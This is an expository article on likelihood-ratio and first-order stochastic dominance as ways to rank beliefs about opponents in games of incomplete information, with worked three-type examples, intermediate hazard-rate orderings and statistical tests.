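# Likelihood-Ratio Dominance and First-Order Stochastic Dominance as Orderings of Beliefs about Opponents

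## Beliefs about opponents and the two ways of ranking them

First-order stochastic dominance and likelihood-ratio dominance are two ways of ranking one probability distribution above another. Game theorists use both to compare a player's beliefs about an opponent. For example, a firm may come to think that its rival is more efficient, or a bidder may come to think that the other bidders want the prize more. These beliefs are probability distributions, so predicting how the player will react requires a definition of "more" that applies to distributions. Likelihood-ratio dominance is the stricter ordering because it implies first-order stochastic dominance but is not implied by it. Some predictions that hold under likelihood-ratio dominance fail when only first-order stochastic dominance is assumed.

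### Types, beliefs and best responses

In a game, several players each choose an action, and each player's payoff depends on what the others choose. In a game with private information, at least one player knows something relevant that the others do not. This private knowledge is called the player's type. Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) lists several examples from earlier models: the talent of a worker looking for a job, the production cost of an established firm, and the most that a bidder would pay for the object on sale. Types here are ordered, and in the running example an opponent is weak, middling or strong.

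A player who cannot see the opponent's type assigns a probability g(t) to each type t. Let u(a, t) be the player's payoff from action a against type t. The expected payoff from a is the sum of u(a, t)g(t) over all types, and a best response is an action that maximizes this sum. When the player cares only about what the opponent does, and not about the opponent's type, the same formula applies with the opponent's actions in place of types.

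A player can buy, for 2 units, a defence that prevents a loss of 7 against a strong opponent and does nothing against the other two types. If the player believes the three types have probabilities (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), with the strong type last, the defence saves 0.3 × 7 = 2.1 on average, so it is worth buying. If the belief changes to (0.1, 0.65, 0.25), the average saving falls to 0.25 × 7 = 1.75, so the player should not buy it.

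Whether the opponent's average strength rose or fell depends on how the types are scored. If they are scored 1, 2 and 3, the average rose from 2 to 2.15, even though the player now spends less on defence. If they are scored 1, 2 and 10, it fell from 4.1 to 3.9. The choice is arbitrary because nothing in the example says that the step from middling to strong is the same size as the step from weak to middling. Even once the scores are settled, a comparison of averages can miss the part of the distribution that matters for the decision.

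### First-order stochastic dominance

Under first-order stochastic dominance (FOSD), belief g dominates belief f if, for every threshold, g gives at least as much probability as f to types above it. Equivalently, G(t) ≤ F(t) for every t, where G(t) and F(t) are the probabilities under g and f of a type no higher than t. Statisticians call this relation the usual stochastic order, the name used in *Kernel Characterisations of Stochastic Orders Within Parametric Density Families* (2026).

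Three beliefs will recur from here on:

| Belief | Weak | Middling | Strong | At least middling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.8 |

With three types, there are only two thresholds to check, and the last two columns show the probability of meeting each. B and C both dominate A because each assigns a higher probability than A to both "at least middling" and "strong". B also dominates C because they assign the same probability to "at least middling" and B assigns a higher probability to "strong".

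Economists often start from a different definition, as *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) does. Call a function of the type nondecreasing if it never gives a higher type a smaller value. Then g dominates f when every nondecreasing function has at least as high an expected value under g as under f. The two definitions pick out the same pairs. For three types, the expected value of any function u is

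u(weak) + [u(middling) − u(weak)] × P(at least middling) + [u(strong) − u(middling)] × P(strong).

If u is nondecreasing, neither bracket is negative, so raising the two threshold probabilities cannot lower the total. The converse follows from functions that equal 0 up to some threshold and 1 above it. The expected value of such a function is the probability of a type above its threshold, so if every such function has a higher expected value under g, every threshold probability is also higher under g.

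A nondecreasing function scores the types in a way that respects their order, so FOSD holds exactly when the average score is at least as high under every such scoring. This avoids the problem with averages, but it leaves many pairs of beliefs unranked. For example, the belief (0.1, 0.65, 0.25) gives more probability than A to "at least middling" but less to "strong", so neither dominates the other. *Rationalizability and Monotonocity in Games with Incomplete Information* (2025) plots such a pair.

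Sarver (2023), in *Microeconomic Theory Lecture Notes*, proves the equivalence with a construction that also makes the ordering more concrete. Suppose a single random number between 0 and 1 determines the opponent under each belief. Under A, a number up to 0.3 gives a weak opponent, one from 0.3 to 0.7 a middling opponent, and anything higher a strong one. Under C, the cut-offs are 0.2 and 0.55. Whatever the number, the opponent from C is at least as strong as the opponent from A. In 10% of draws, a weak opponent under A becomes a middling one under C, and in another 15% a middling opponent becomes a strong one. Opponents can be matched this way whenever FOSD holds, so moving up in FOSD amounts to making some opponents stronger and none weaker. Unlike FOSD, the second ordering limits which opponents can be made stronger.

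### Likelihood-ratio dominance

Belief g likelihood-ratio dominates belief f if the ratio g(t)/f(t) never falls as the type t rises. The ratio records how much more probable a type is under g than under f, so the condition asks the shift in probability to favour each type at least as much as the one below it. Both orderings allow ties, and every belief dominates itself. (Milgrom's version of FOSD is strict and requires a difference somewhere.)

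| Comparison | FOSD? | Ratio at weak | Ratio at middling | Ratio at strong | Likelihood-ratio dominance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C over A | Yes | 0.67 | 0.875 | 1.5 | Yes |
| B over A | Yes | 0.67 | 0.5 | 2 | No |
| B over C | Yes | 1 | 0.57 | 1.33 | No |

For g to likelihood-ratio dominate f, the odds of the higher of any two types against the lower must be at least as great under g as under f. B does not dominate A in this sense, because the odds of a middling opponent against a weak one are 4 to 3 under A but only even under B. A player who moves from A to B thinks a strong opponent twice as likely as before, but also thinks that an opponent who is not strong is more likely to be weak.

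B also first-order stochastically dominates C, yet C likelihood-ratio dominates A and B does not. So the stricter ordering does not simply require a larger upward shift. Moving 15 percentage points of probability in C from middling to strong opponents gives B, and that change removes the likelihood-ratio dominance over A.

The ratio causes trouble when f gives some type no probability at all, because dividing by zero has no meaning. Theorists therefore often multiply out. Belief g likelihood-ratio dominates f if

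g(t')f(t) ≥ g(t)f(t') whenever t' is above t.

When both beliefs are positive everywhere, this cross-product form is the ratio condition rearranged. It also applies when the beliefs rule out different types. In one of Sarver's examples, one belief is uniform between 0 and b and the other is uniform between 0 and some larger number a. The ratio is undefined above b, but the cross-product inequality still holds, so the wider belief dominates. Zeros can also prevent a likelihood-ratio ranking. The belief (0.4, 0, 0.6) dominates (0.5, 0.5, 0) in FOSD but not in likelihood ratio, because the cross-product inequality for the weak and middling types would require 0 × 0.5 to be at least 0.4 × 0.5.

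*On Stochastic Orders and Total Positivity* (Dümbgen and Mösching, 2022) extends the cross-product form from single types to sets of types. The probabilities of t and t' are replaced by those of any low set and any high set, where every type in the high set is above every type in the low set. When the number of types is finite, the set version follows from summing the inequalities for individual pairs. It also covers distributions that have no density. Dümbgen and Mösching use it to show that likelihood-ratio dominance is a partial order, so if g dominates f and h dominates g, then h dominates f.

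The idea came from statistics. Karlin and Rubin (1956), in *The Theory of Decision Procedures for Distributions with Monotone Likelihood Ratio*, considered a statistician who sees a single number and must choose an action without knowing which distribution produced it. They assumed that for any two candidate distributions the likelihood ratio moves in one direction as the number grows, as it does in the normal, binomial and Poisson families. Given suitable conditions on the losses, the statistician can then consider only rules under which the action also moves in one direction as the number grows. With two actions, such a rule chooses one action below a cut-off and the other above it.

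Twenty-five years later Milgrom brought the same property into information economics. He observed that many economic models already relied on behaviour that rises with type, but theorists had no way to represent "good news" about an unknown quantity. The monotone likelihood ratio property (MLRP) provided one. A family of distributions indexed by a parameter has the MLRP when a higher parameter always gives a likelihood-ratio dominant distribution. Milgrom's theorem connects the property to how people revise their beliefs after a signal.

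### From types to actions

Often the opponent's action, such as a bid, a price or the size of an army, is what helps or hurts a player. A belief about actions combines a belief about types with a view of what each type does. *Rationalizability and Monotonocity in Games with Incomplete Information* compares these two parts separately. The first question is whether the belief about actions rises when the belief about types rises and the view of what each type does stays fixed.

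A ranking of beliefs about the opponent's type carries over to beliefs about the opponent's action if the opponent's strategy, the rule that assigns an action to each type, never assigns a lower action to a higher type. Many models have such strategies, including those Milgrom cites, in which more talented workers buy more education and bidders with higher valuations bid more. For FOSD, if u is a nondecreasing function of the action and the action is a nondecreasing function of the type, then u is a nondecreasing function of the type, so its expected value is at least as high under the higher-ranked belief about types.

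If a strategy gives every type a different action, the actions only relabel the types, so the ratios used in likelihood-ratio dominance do not change. *Testing for Monotone Equilibrium Strategies in Games of Incomplete Information* (2026) uses the same one-to-one link to go from actions back to types: when bids rise strictly and continuously with type, each bid inside the range comes from exactly one type, and the distribution of bids determines the distribution of types.

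Several types may also pool by choosing the same action. Suppose weak and middling opponents both make a low effort and strong ones make a high effort. Over the two efforts, belief A becomes (0.7, 0.3) and belief C becomes (0.55, 0.45), so the ratios of C to A are 0.79 and 1.5. The 0.79 is a weighted average of the old ratios 0.67 and 0.875, so it must stay below the ratio for strong opponents. The inequality for sets of types gives the same result in general. Joag-dev and colleagues (1995) note that applying the same nondecreasing transformation to the types under both beliefs preserves both orderings, along with some that lie between them.

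Pooling can create likelihood-ratio dominance where there was none. Under the same strategy, B becomes (0.4, 0.6), and its ratios to A are 0.57 and 2. Pooling has averaged out the dip at the middling type. With only two actions, FOSD and likelihood-ratio dominance are equivalent, so a player whose opponent makes a yes-or-no choice can ignore the difference between the two orderings.

This guarantee does not hold if the strategy does not rise with type. For example, if middling opponents fight hard while weak ones give up and strong ones do not bother, the probability of a hard fight is 0.4 under A, 0.35 under C and 0.2 under B. In this example, the player should expect less fighting when the opponent is stronger in the FOSD sense.

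Opponents may also randomise. Let p(a|t) be the probability that type t takes action a. FOSD carries over to actions if the distribution of actions itself rises in FOSD with the type, by the same argument as before: the expected value of any nondecreasing u is then nondecreasing in the type. Likelihood-ratio dominance needs more. The action distributions must have the MLRP, with the type as the parameter. The reason is an identity that *Loading Monotonicity of Weighted Premiums, and Total Positivity Properties of Weight Functions* (2018) calls the basic composition formula and takes from Karlin's work. Write g*(a) and f*(a) for the probabilities of action a that follow from the type beliefs g and f. For a higher action a' and a lower action a,

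g*(a')f*(a) − g*(a)f*(a') = the sum, over all pairs of types with t' above t, of [g(t')f(t) − g(t)f(t')] × [p(a'|t')p(a|t) − p(a'|t)p(a|t')].

The first bracket is nonnegative if g likelihood-ratio dominates f, and the second is nonnegative if the action distributions have the MLRP. If both conditions hold, the left side is also nonnegative, which is the cross-product condition for actions.

Neither requirement can be relaxed if the ranking is to carry over for every pair of beliefs. Certainty that the opponent is strong dominates certainty that the opponent is middling, in both the likelihood-ratio and first-order stochastic senses. Someone certain of the opponent's type expects that type's action distribution, so the action distributions of the two types must have the required ranking.

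Likelihood-ratio dominance over types need not carry over to actions. In an example with three actions, low, medium and high, weak and middling opponents choose them with probabilities (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), and strong opponents with probabilities (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). These distributions rise with type in FOSD but lack the MLRP. A player with belief A expects actions with probabilities (0.27, 0.34, 0.39), and a player with belief C expects (0.255, 0.31, 0.435). The ratios of C's probabilities to A's are 0.94, 0.91 and 1.12, which fall before they rise. So although C likelihood-ratio dominates A over types, it dominates A over actions only in the FOSD sense.

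Suppose instead that the player keeps belief A about types but decides that some types act more aggressively. If weak, middling and strong opponents used to choose low, medium and high, and middling ones now choose high as well, the belief about actions moves from (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) to (0.3, 0, 0.7). No type has lowered its action, so the new belief dominates the old one by FOSD. But the ratios of new to old probabilities are 1, 0 and 2.33. Because they fall and then rise, the likelihood-ratio order does not rank the two beliefs, even though the player is sure that every type is at least as aggressive as before.

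## Why likelihood-ratio dominance is the stricter ordering, and when it fails

If belief g likelihood-ratio dominates belief f, then g also dominates f in FOSD. To prove this, suppose that every type has positive probability under f. The average of the ratio g(t)/f(t), weighted by f, is the sum of g(t) over all types, which is 1, so the ratio cannot be below 1 everywhere or above 1 everywhere. Because the ratio never falls as t rises, it must stay at or below 1 up to some type and at or above 1 from there on. Therefore g is f with probability moved from types below some point to types above it.

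The differences f(s) − g(s), added up over all types s no higher than t, give F(t) − G(t). As t increases, this running total starts from zero, rises or stays level while the ratio is at or below 1, then falls or stays level, and ends at zero because both beliefs sum to 1. It is therefore never negative, so G(t) ≤ F(t) for every t, which is FOSD. For C over A, the differences are 0.1, 0.05 and −0.15, and the running totals are 0.1, 0.15 and 0.

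When f gives some types no probability, the cross-product form still implies first-order dominance. Dümbgen and Mösching apply it to the set of types up to t and the set of types above t, which gives [1 − G(t)]F(t) ≥ G(t)[1 − F(t)]. The product G(t)F(t) cancels, leaving F(t) ≥ G(t).

The proof with running totals assumes that the ratio rises throughout, but it needs the ratio to cross 1 only once. B's ratios to A fall before they rise but cross 1 once, so the running totals (0.1, 0.3 and 0) are never negative. FOSD can hold even when the ratio crosses 1 more than once. Compared with a belief that four types are equally likely, the belief (0.15, 0.3, 0.2, 0.35) has ratios 0.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.4, which cross 1 three times. The running totals are 0.1, 0.05, 0.1 and 0, so FOSD still holds.

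### Two types, then three

With two types, as with two actions, the orderings coincide. If g gives the high type at least as much probability as f does, it gives the low type at most as much, so the ratio g/f is at most 1 at the low type and at least 1 at the high type.

Both beliefs must concern the same two types, though. Sarver compares a distribution over 0 and a with a distribution over 0 and b, where a is larger than b. Suppose a player believes an opponent has either no army or 8 divisions, with equal probability, and then learns that the larger figure should be 10. This is clearly an upward revision, and FOSD ranks it as one. But the two beliefs together cover three army sizes, and the new belief assigns zero probability to the middle one and positive probability to the lowest, so likelihood-ratio dominance fails.

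With three types of opponent (weak, middling and strong), FOSD restricts only the probabilities of the weak and strong types. Likelihood-ratio dominance also requires the likelihood ratio for the middling type to lie between the ratios for the other two.

If the probability of a weak opponent falls from 0.3 in A to 0.2, the new belief dominates A in FOSD when its probability of a strong opponent is between 0.3 and 0.8. It likelihood-ratio dominates A only when that probability is between about 0.34 and 0.53. C, at 0.45, is inside this narrower range, and B, at 0.6, is above it. When all beliefs over three types are plotted by their weak and strong probabilities, those that likelihood-ratio dominate A fill about 52% of the area of those that dominate it in FOSD.

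### Two orderings in between

Theorists also use two orderings that are stricter than FOSD but weaker than likelihood-ratio dominance. Hazard-rate dominance means that g still first-order dominates f whenever the player learns that the type is above some threshold. Reverse-hazard-rate dominance means the same when the player learns that the type is below some threshold. Auction theorists rely on the reverse version because a bidder who wins learns that the opponents bid less.

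The names come from the study of lifetimes, where the hazard rate at age t is the chance that a machine fails at that age, given that it has lasted until then. Rüschendorf (1991), in *On Conditional Stochastic Ordering of Distributions*, points out that survival analysts get more from comparing two lifetimes given survival to age t than from comparing them at the outset. For beliefs, the hazard rate is g(t) divided by the probability of a type at or above t. *Stochastic Ordering of Exponential Family Distributions and Their Mixtures* (2009) defines g as dominating f when g's hazard rate is nowhere higher than f's. The reverse hazard rate instead divides g(t) by the probability of a type at or below t, and g dominates f when g's reverse hazard rate is nowhere lower than f's. Some statisticians, such as El Barmi and McKeague, call hazard-rate dominance "uniform stochastic ordering".

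Both conditions restrict the same ratio as likelihood-ratio dominance, g(t)/f(t), but they compare it with averages instead of with its values at neighbouring types. Hazard-rate dominance requires the ratio at each type to be no higher than its f-weighted average over that type and all higher types. Reverse-hazard-rate dominance requires it to be no lower than its f-weighted average over that type and all lower types. A ratio that never falls as the type rises meets both requirements, so likelihood-ratio dominance implies both orderings. Each ordering implies FOSD, because a threshold at the bottom of the scale (for hazard-rate dominance) or at the top (for reverse-hazard-rate dominance) excludes no types.

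FOSD holds in every row of this table. In the last two rows, the lower-ranked belief gives four types equal probability.

| Comparison | Ratios, lowest type first | Hazard-rate? | Reverse-hazard-rate? | Likelihood-ratio? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C over A | 0.67, 0.875, 1.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B over A | 0.67, 0.5, 2 | Yes | No | No |
| A over (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.5, 2, 1.5 | No | Yes | No |
| (0.1, 0.25, 0.2, 0.45) over equal | 0.4, 1, 0.8, 1.8 | Yes | Yes | No |
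| (0.15, 0.3, 0.2, 0.35) over equal | 0.6, 1.2, 0.8, 1.4 | No | No | No |

If a player learns that the opponent is at least middling, the probability of a strong opponent becomes 75% under B and 43% under A, so B still ranks higher. If the player instead learns that the opponent is not strong, the ranking reverses, because the odds of a middling opponent against a weak one are lower under B.

Comparing A with (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) gives the opposite result. Under A, an opponent who is not strong is more likely to be middling (57% against 25%), but an opponent who is at least middling is less likely to be strong (43% against 50%). So neither intermediate ordering implies the other.

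With three types, whenever FOSD holds, at least one of the two intermediate orderings also holds, and the two intermediate orderings together are equivalent to likelihood-ratio dominance. Neither statement holds in general with four types, as the last two rows show.

Derbazi (2026), in *Stochastic Ordering under Weaker Likelihood-Ratio Shape Conditions*, explains the B over A pattern in general. If the ratio g(t)/f(t) falls and then rises, FOSD and hazard-rate dominance are equivalent, and both hold exactly when the ratio starts at or below 1. Hazard-rate dominance requires the ratio at each type to be no higher than its average from that type up. While the ratio is falling, it is at or below 1, and under FOSD that average is at least 1. Once the ratio is rising, its value at each type is no higher than its values at later types, so it is no higher than the average. *Sufficient Conditions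 for Some Stochastic Orders of Discrete Random Variables* (2026) studies the same situation for discrete distributions.

Derbazi's example measures strength by the absolute value of a variable with Student's t distribution, a bell-shaped curve whose tails get heavier as a parameter called the degrees of freedom falls. The version with fewer degrees of freedom dominates the version with more in the hazard-rate order. The likelihood-ratio order does not rank them, because the likelihood ratio falls until strength reaches 1 and then rises.

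Reversing the scale of types swaps the two intermediate orderings, as Lynch, Mimmack and Proschan (1984) note in *TP2 Orderings*. So if a ratio rises and then falls, but ends at or above 1, FOSD is equivalent to reverse-hazard-rate dominance. A's ratios to (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) have this shape.

### Dominance on every interval

The four-type belief (0.1, 0.25, 0.2, 0.45) passes both intermediate tests against equal probabilities but fails the likelihood-ratio test. It fails when the player learns that the opponent is one of the two middle types, because the higher of the two then has probability 44%, compared with 50% under equal probabilities. News that rules out types at only one end of the scale cannot isolate this pair, so the intermediate tests do not detect the failure.

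The belief g likelihood-ratio dominates the belief f if and only if, for every interval to which both give positive probability, g dominates f in FOSD after both are conditioned on the type lying in that interval. Whitt's *Uniform Conditional Stochastic Order* (1980) introduced the order in its title and showed that it is equivalent to the monotone likelihood ratio property for distributions on a line. Part of Whitt's motivation was to compare decisions when some possible outcomes may drop out.

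The proof is short when there are finitely many types and both beliefs give each one positive probability. Conditioning on an interval divides each belief by a constant, so it multiplies the ratio g(t)/f(t) by a constant inside the interval. If the ratio never fell before conditioning, it still never falls, and FOSD follows by the argument with running totals. Conversely, if FOSD holds after conditioning on any interval, it holds for intervals that contain just two neighbouring types. With two types, FOSD is equivalent to the ratio not falling from the lower type to the higher. Since this is true of every neighbouring pair, the ratio never falls.

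Continuous types need a limiting argument. Sarver compares the probabilities of neighbouring intervals, then shrinks the intervals to get a comparison of densities. Rüschendorf noticed that Whitt's proof of this direction was complete only for continuous densities. Whitt approximated other densities with continuous ones, but it was unclear whether the approximations kept the conditional ordering. Rüschendorf closed the gap with a different proof, and Dümbgen and Mösching later gave a version that needs no densities. They also show that the result is the same if the news can be any set of types with positive probability, not just an interval.

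The characterisation distinguishes two ways a player can come to expect a stronger opponent. If the player's belief moves from A to C, then after any report that rules out some types, the player expects an opponent at least as strong as A would have implied after the same report. If the belief moves from A to B, this is not guaranteed. Reports that make some types less likely without ruling them out raise the further question of how the player should update.

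### Families where the ratio rises

Many standard families of distributions satisfy the stricter ordering. In each row below, g has the second, higher parameter value, and the ratio omits a positive factor that does not depend on t.

| Family | Ratio g(t)/f(t) |
|---|---|
| Normal, means μ < ν, common variance σ² | exp[(ν − μ)t/σ²] |
| Poisson, means λ < κ | (κ/λ)^t |
| Binomial, n trials, success probabilities p < q | [q(1 − p)/(p(1 − q))]^t |
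| Gamma, shapes α ≤ α′, scales β ≤ β′ | t^(α′ − α) × exp[(1/β − 1/β′)t] |

In the first three rows, each extra unit of t multiplies the ratio by the same number. For Poisson means of 3 and 2, that number is 1.5, so if t is the number of ships an opponent has, each extra ship is equally strong evidence for the higher mean. All three belong to the exponential family, whose densities have the form h(t)c(θ)exp[w(θ)t]. The factor h(t) cancels from the ratio, leaving a constant times exp{[w(θ′) − w(θ)]t}. The family therefore has the MLRP when w rises with the parameter θ, a condition that also appears in *When Are Trade-Off Functions Testable from Finite Samples?* (2026).

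Likelihood-ratio dominance can fail between binomials with different numbers of trials even when FOSD holds. Suppose a player believes the opponent has one possible ally, who joins with probability 0.5, then learns that there are two, each joining independently with probability 0.3. The probabilities of 0, 1 and 2 allies change from (0.5, 0.5, 0) to (0.49, 0.42, 0.09). FOSD holds, but the ratio of new to old probability falls from 0.98 at no allies to 0.84 at one. Likelihood-ratio dominance would require each of the two allies to join with probability at least 1/3, while FOSD requires only about 0.293. *Stochastic ordering of classical discrete distributions* (2009) makes the general point that the likelihood-ratio condition is sufficient but not necessary for FOSD between binomials.

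Another large class comes from shifting a distribution upward. Suppose every type gains d units of strength, so that g(t) = f(t − d). The logarithm of the ratio g(t)/f(t) is log f(t − d) − log f(t). As t rises, this changes at a rate equal to the slope of log f at t − d minus its slope at t. If the slope of log f never rises, the ratio never falls, and g likelihood-ratio dominates f. Densities with this property are called log-concave, and they include the normal, the logistic and the uniform. Lynch and colleagues credit Keilson and Sumita (1982) with proving the converse, that if every upward shift of a density likelihood-ratio dominates it, the density is log-concave.

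The Laplace density, which falls off exponentially on both sides of a peak, is a borderline case. When the peak moves from 0 to d, the ratio of the shifted density to the original is flat below 0, rises between 0 and d, and is flat again above d. The ratio never falls, so the ordering holds, but all opponents above d are equally strong evidence for the shifted belief.

Ruling out low types also produces a new belief that likelihood-ratio dominates the original, whatever the original distribution. If a player with belief A learns that the opponent is not weak, the new belief is (0, 0.57, 0.43), and its ratios to A are 0, 1.43 and 1.43. In general, the ratio is zero below the cut-off and constant above it. Ruling out high types produces a new belief that the original likelihood-ratio dominates.

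Relabelling the types without changing their order leaves the likelihood ratios unchanged. So if the logarithm of an opponent's wealth is normal with a known variance, a higher mean gives a likelihood-ratio dominant distribution of wealth itself. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) extends its list of families in this way to log-normal, log-gamma and logit-normal distributions.

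### Shifts that break the ordering

The Cauchy distribution has a bell-shaped density proportional to 1/(1 + t²), where t is strength, and its tails are so heavy that it has no mean. If every type gains one unit of strength, FOSD holds, as it does for any upward shift. The ratio of the new density to the old is (1 + t²)/[1 + (t − 1)²]. This ratio is close to 1 at very low strengths, falls to 0.38 at t = −0.62, rises to 2.62 at t = 1.62, and then falls back towards 1, so an opponent with strength 1,000 is almost equally probable under the two beliefs. Likelihood-ratio dominance fails because the ratio does not rise steadily with strength.

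Both intermediate orderings fail here too. Suppose the player learns that the opponent's strength is above 5. The chance that it is also above 10 was 50% before the shift and is 45% after it, even though every opponent has become stronger. The chance falls because the shift moves many opponents from just below 5 to above it, while the heavy tail beyond hardly changes.

Two normal distributions with different variances are not ordered even by FOSD, however far apart their means are. Dümbgen and Mösching compare one with mean 1 and variance 1 to another with mean 3 and variance 6. The ratio of the wider distribution's density to the narrower one's goes to infinity at both ends of the scale. The wider distribution therefore has more probability in both tails, and neither dominates the other. For example, the probability of a type below −1 is 2.3% under the distribution with the lower mean and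 5.1% under the one with the higher mean. Dümbgen and Mösching also give two gamma distributions with the same means and variances as these normals. The likelihood-ratio order does rank the gamma pair, so the failure does not come from the means and variances alone.

The simplest failure involves three types. If some probability moves from weak to middling opponents while the probability of strong ones stays the same, the ratio is below 1 at weak, above 1 at middling and exactly 1 at strong, so it always falls from middling to strong. For example, A might become (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), with ratios 0.67, 1.25 and 1. Probability has moved only toward stronger types, but a player who learns that the opponent is at least middling should now put the chance of a strong one at 37.5% instead of 43%.

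Two improvements that each violate likelihood-ratio dominance can add up to one that satisfies it. This happens in the running example and in a similar example from Sarver, which cuts a uniform distribution into thirds. In the running example, the second move starts from (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and shifts 0.15 from middling to strong, which gives C. The ratios for this move are 1, 0.7 and 1.5, so it violates the ordering, as the first move did. But C likelihood-ratio dominates A. Checking a change in beliefs one step at a time can therefore wrongly suggest that the whole change fails.

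### Mixing scenarios

A player may be unsure which of several scenarios holds and have a different belief about the opponent in each. The player's overall belief is then a weighted average of these beliefs. If the belief in every scenario rises in FOSD and the weights stay the same, the overall belief rises too, because each of its threshold probabilities is a weighted average of the corresponding probabilities in the scenarios, none of which has fallen.

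Likelihood-ratio dominance does not carry over in this way. Consider two equally weighted scenarios. In one, the belief stays at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). In the other, it moves from certainty that the opponent is weak to certainty that the opponent is middling. The change satisfies likelihood-ratio dominance in each scenario. But the overall belief goes from (0.67, 0.17, 0.17) to (0.17, 0.67, 0.17), so the ratios of new to old probabilities are 0.25, 4 and 1, and the drop from 4 to 1 violates likelihood-ratio dominance.

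This happens because the opponent's type is evidence about the scenario. Before the change, an opponent who was at least middling had to come from the unchanged scenario, where half of such opponents are strong. After the change, most opponents who are at least middling come from the other scenario, where none are strong. The chance that an opponent who is at least middling is strong falls from 50% to 20%, which also violates hazard-rate dominance. If the opponent in the changing scenario instead moves from surely middling to surely strong, the mixture violates reverse-hazard-rate dominance, so mixing does not preserve the intermediate orderings either.

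Mixing preserves likelihood-ratio dominance in some cases. Rüschendorf, generalising a result of Whitt's, shows that if a fixed belief g dominates the belief in every scenario, it also dominates the mixture of those beliefs. The cross-product inequality g(t′)f(t) ≥ g(t)f(t′) is linear in f, so averaging over different versions of f preserves it. By the same reasoning, dominance survives mixing when the new belief in each scenario dominates the old beliefs in all scenarios, not only its own. The example does not meet this condition because "surely middling" does not dominate (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

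The weights may also change while the scenarios stay fixed. If the scenarios are ranked from low to high by the likelihood-ratio order, and the weights move up in that order, so does the mixture. This follows from the composition identity used earlier to get from beliefs about types to beliefs about actions, with scenarios in place of types. Lynch and colleagues prove matching results for the two intermediate orderings and show that the ranking of the scenarios is necessary as well as sufficient.

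### Testing the orderings in data

An analyst who has samples of past opponents from two populations can check which ordering the data support. A common tool is the ordinal dominance curve. For each threshold t, plot G(t) on the horizontal axis and F(t) on the vertical axis, and join the points from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Tang, Wang and Tebbs (2017), in *Nonparametric goodness of fit tests for uniform stochastic ordering*, show how three of the orderings appear in this picture:

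- FOSD of g over f puts the curve on or above the diagonal.
- Hazard-rate dominance makes the line from the curve to the top right corner grow no steeper as the point on the curve moves right, a property that Tang and colleagues call star-shaped.
- Likelihood-ratio dominance makes the curve concave, because its slope at each point is f(t)/g(t), which must never rise.

For C over A, the slopes of the three segments are 1.5, 1.14 and 0.67, so the curve is concave. For B over A, they are 1.5, 2 and 0.5. That curve lies above the diagonal, but its slope rises at the first corner, so it is not concave.

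A test of FOSD can use the largest distance by which the sample curve dips below the diagonal, rejecting FOSD if the dip is too large to be chance. When the dip is real but small, the analyst may prefer to measure it. *Tests for almost stochastic dominance* (Baíllo, Cárcamo and Mora-Corral, 2024) estimates a violation ratio. For first-order dominance, this is the share of the area between the two cumulative distributions that lies on the wrong side. The paper tests the ratio by bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data.

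The area depends on how far apart the types are, so we again have the problem of scoring them. FOSD does not rank (0.1, 0.65, 0.25) against A. The violation ratio for this pair is 20% when the types are scored 1, 2 and 3, and 67% when they are scored 1, 2 and 10.

A test of likelihood-ratio dominance has to detect a failure of concavity. *Least favorability of the uniform distribution* (Beare, 2020) describes a method that Carolan and Tebbs proposed in 2005, which measures the gap between the sample curve and its least concave majorant, the lowest concave curve that is nowhere below it. If the true curve is concave, the gap should shrink towards zero as the samples grow. For the exact beliefs B and A, the majorant runs straight from (0, 0) to (0.4, 0.7) and passes 0.05 above the corner at (0.2, 0.3). A test of FOSD would not detect this failure, however much data the analyst had, because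 the pair satisfies FOSD.

Choosing the cut-off for rejection is also harder. The test statistic should rarely exceed it by chance, whichever pair of distributions satisfying the ordering produced the data. For FOSD, the worst case is two identical distributions, because a dip below the diagonal is less likely when one strictly dominates the other. Identical distributions also look like the worst case for likelihood-ratio dominance, because their curve is a straight line and the slightest disturbance makes it non-concave.

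Beare and Moon showed in 2015 that a cut-off taken from identical distributions is valid for tests based on the average gap or the root-mean-square gap, but not for tests that put more weight on large gaps, including those based on the largest gap itself. Some concave curves with steep straight stretches near zero make the statistics in these latter tests grow without limit. A test that uses the largest gap with this cut-off can therefore reject a true likelihood-ratio ordering far too often.

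The difficulty disappears if the analyst knows one of the two distributions exactly and samples only from the other. The curve is then an ordinary distribution function, and Beare proves that in large samples the case where the two distributions are identical is the worst one for all these measures. The largest gap, multiplied by the square root of the sample size, is significant at the 5% level when it exceeds 1.43, so a gap of 0.05 in the sample curve becomes significant at about 820 observations.

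All of these concavity tests assume the ordering holds and look for evidence against it, so a pass in a small sample is weak support. Analysts who have independent reasons to believe the ordering can build it into their estimates instead. *Nonparametric maximum likelihood estimation under a likelihood ratio order* (2019) derives the pair of distributions that best fits two samples, among pairs whose density ratio never falls.

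## When a higher action pays more against every higher opponent: first-order dominance suffices

A player who moves from belief A to belief B expects a stronger opponent in the FOSD sense but not in the likelihood-ratio sense. Many strategic arguments don't need the likelihood-ratio ranking, because they concern situations where a higher action yields a higher payoff against a stronger opponent.

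Suppose a player chooses between low and high effort. The incremental gain is the payoff from high effort minus the payoff from low effort, and it depends on the opponent's type. Payoffs have increasing differences if this gain never falls as the type rises, as in this example:

| | Weak | Middling | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| High effort | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Incremental gain | −3 | 1 | 2 |

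The expected gain is 0.1 under A, 0.65 under C and 0.8 under B. If high effort lowered the player's payoff by another 0.5, the player would choose it under C and B but not under A.

In general, increasing differences make the incremental gain a nondecreasing function of the opponent's type. A move up in FOSD never lowers the expected value of such a function. So if high effort was worth choosing under the old belief, it is still worth choosing under the new one.

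Increasing differences restrict only the gap between the two payoffs. In the table, the player does worse against stronger opponents at either effort level. Moving from A to B lowers the expected payoff of high effort from 4.7 to 3.6, but it lowers that of low effort further, from 4.6 to 2.8. The player therefore has more reason to choose high effort, even though they expect to do worse.

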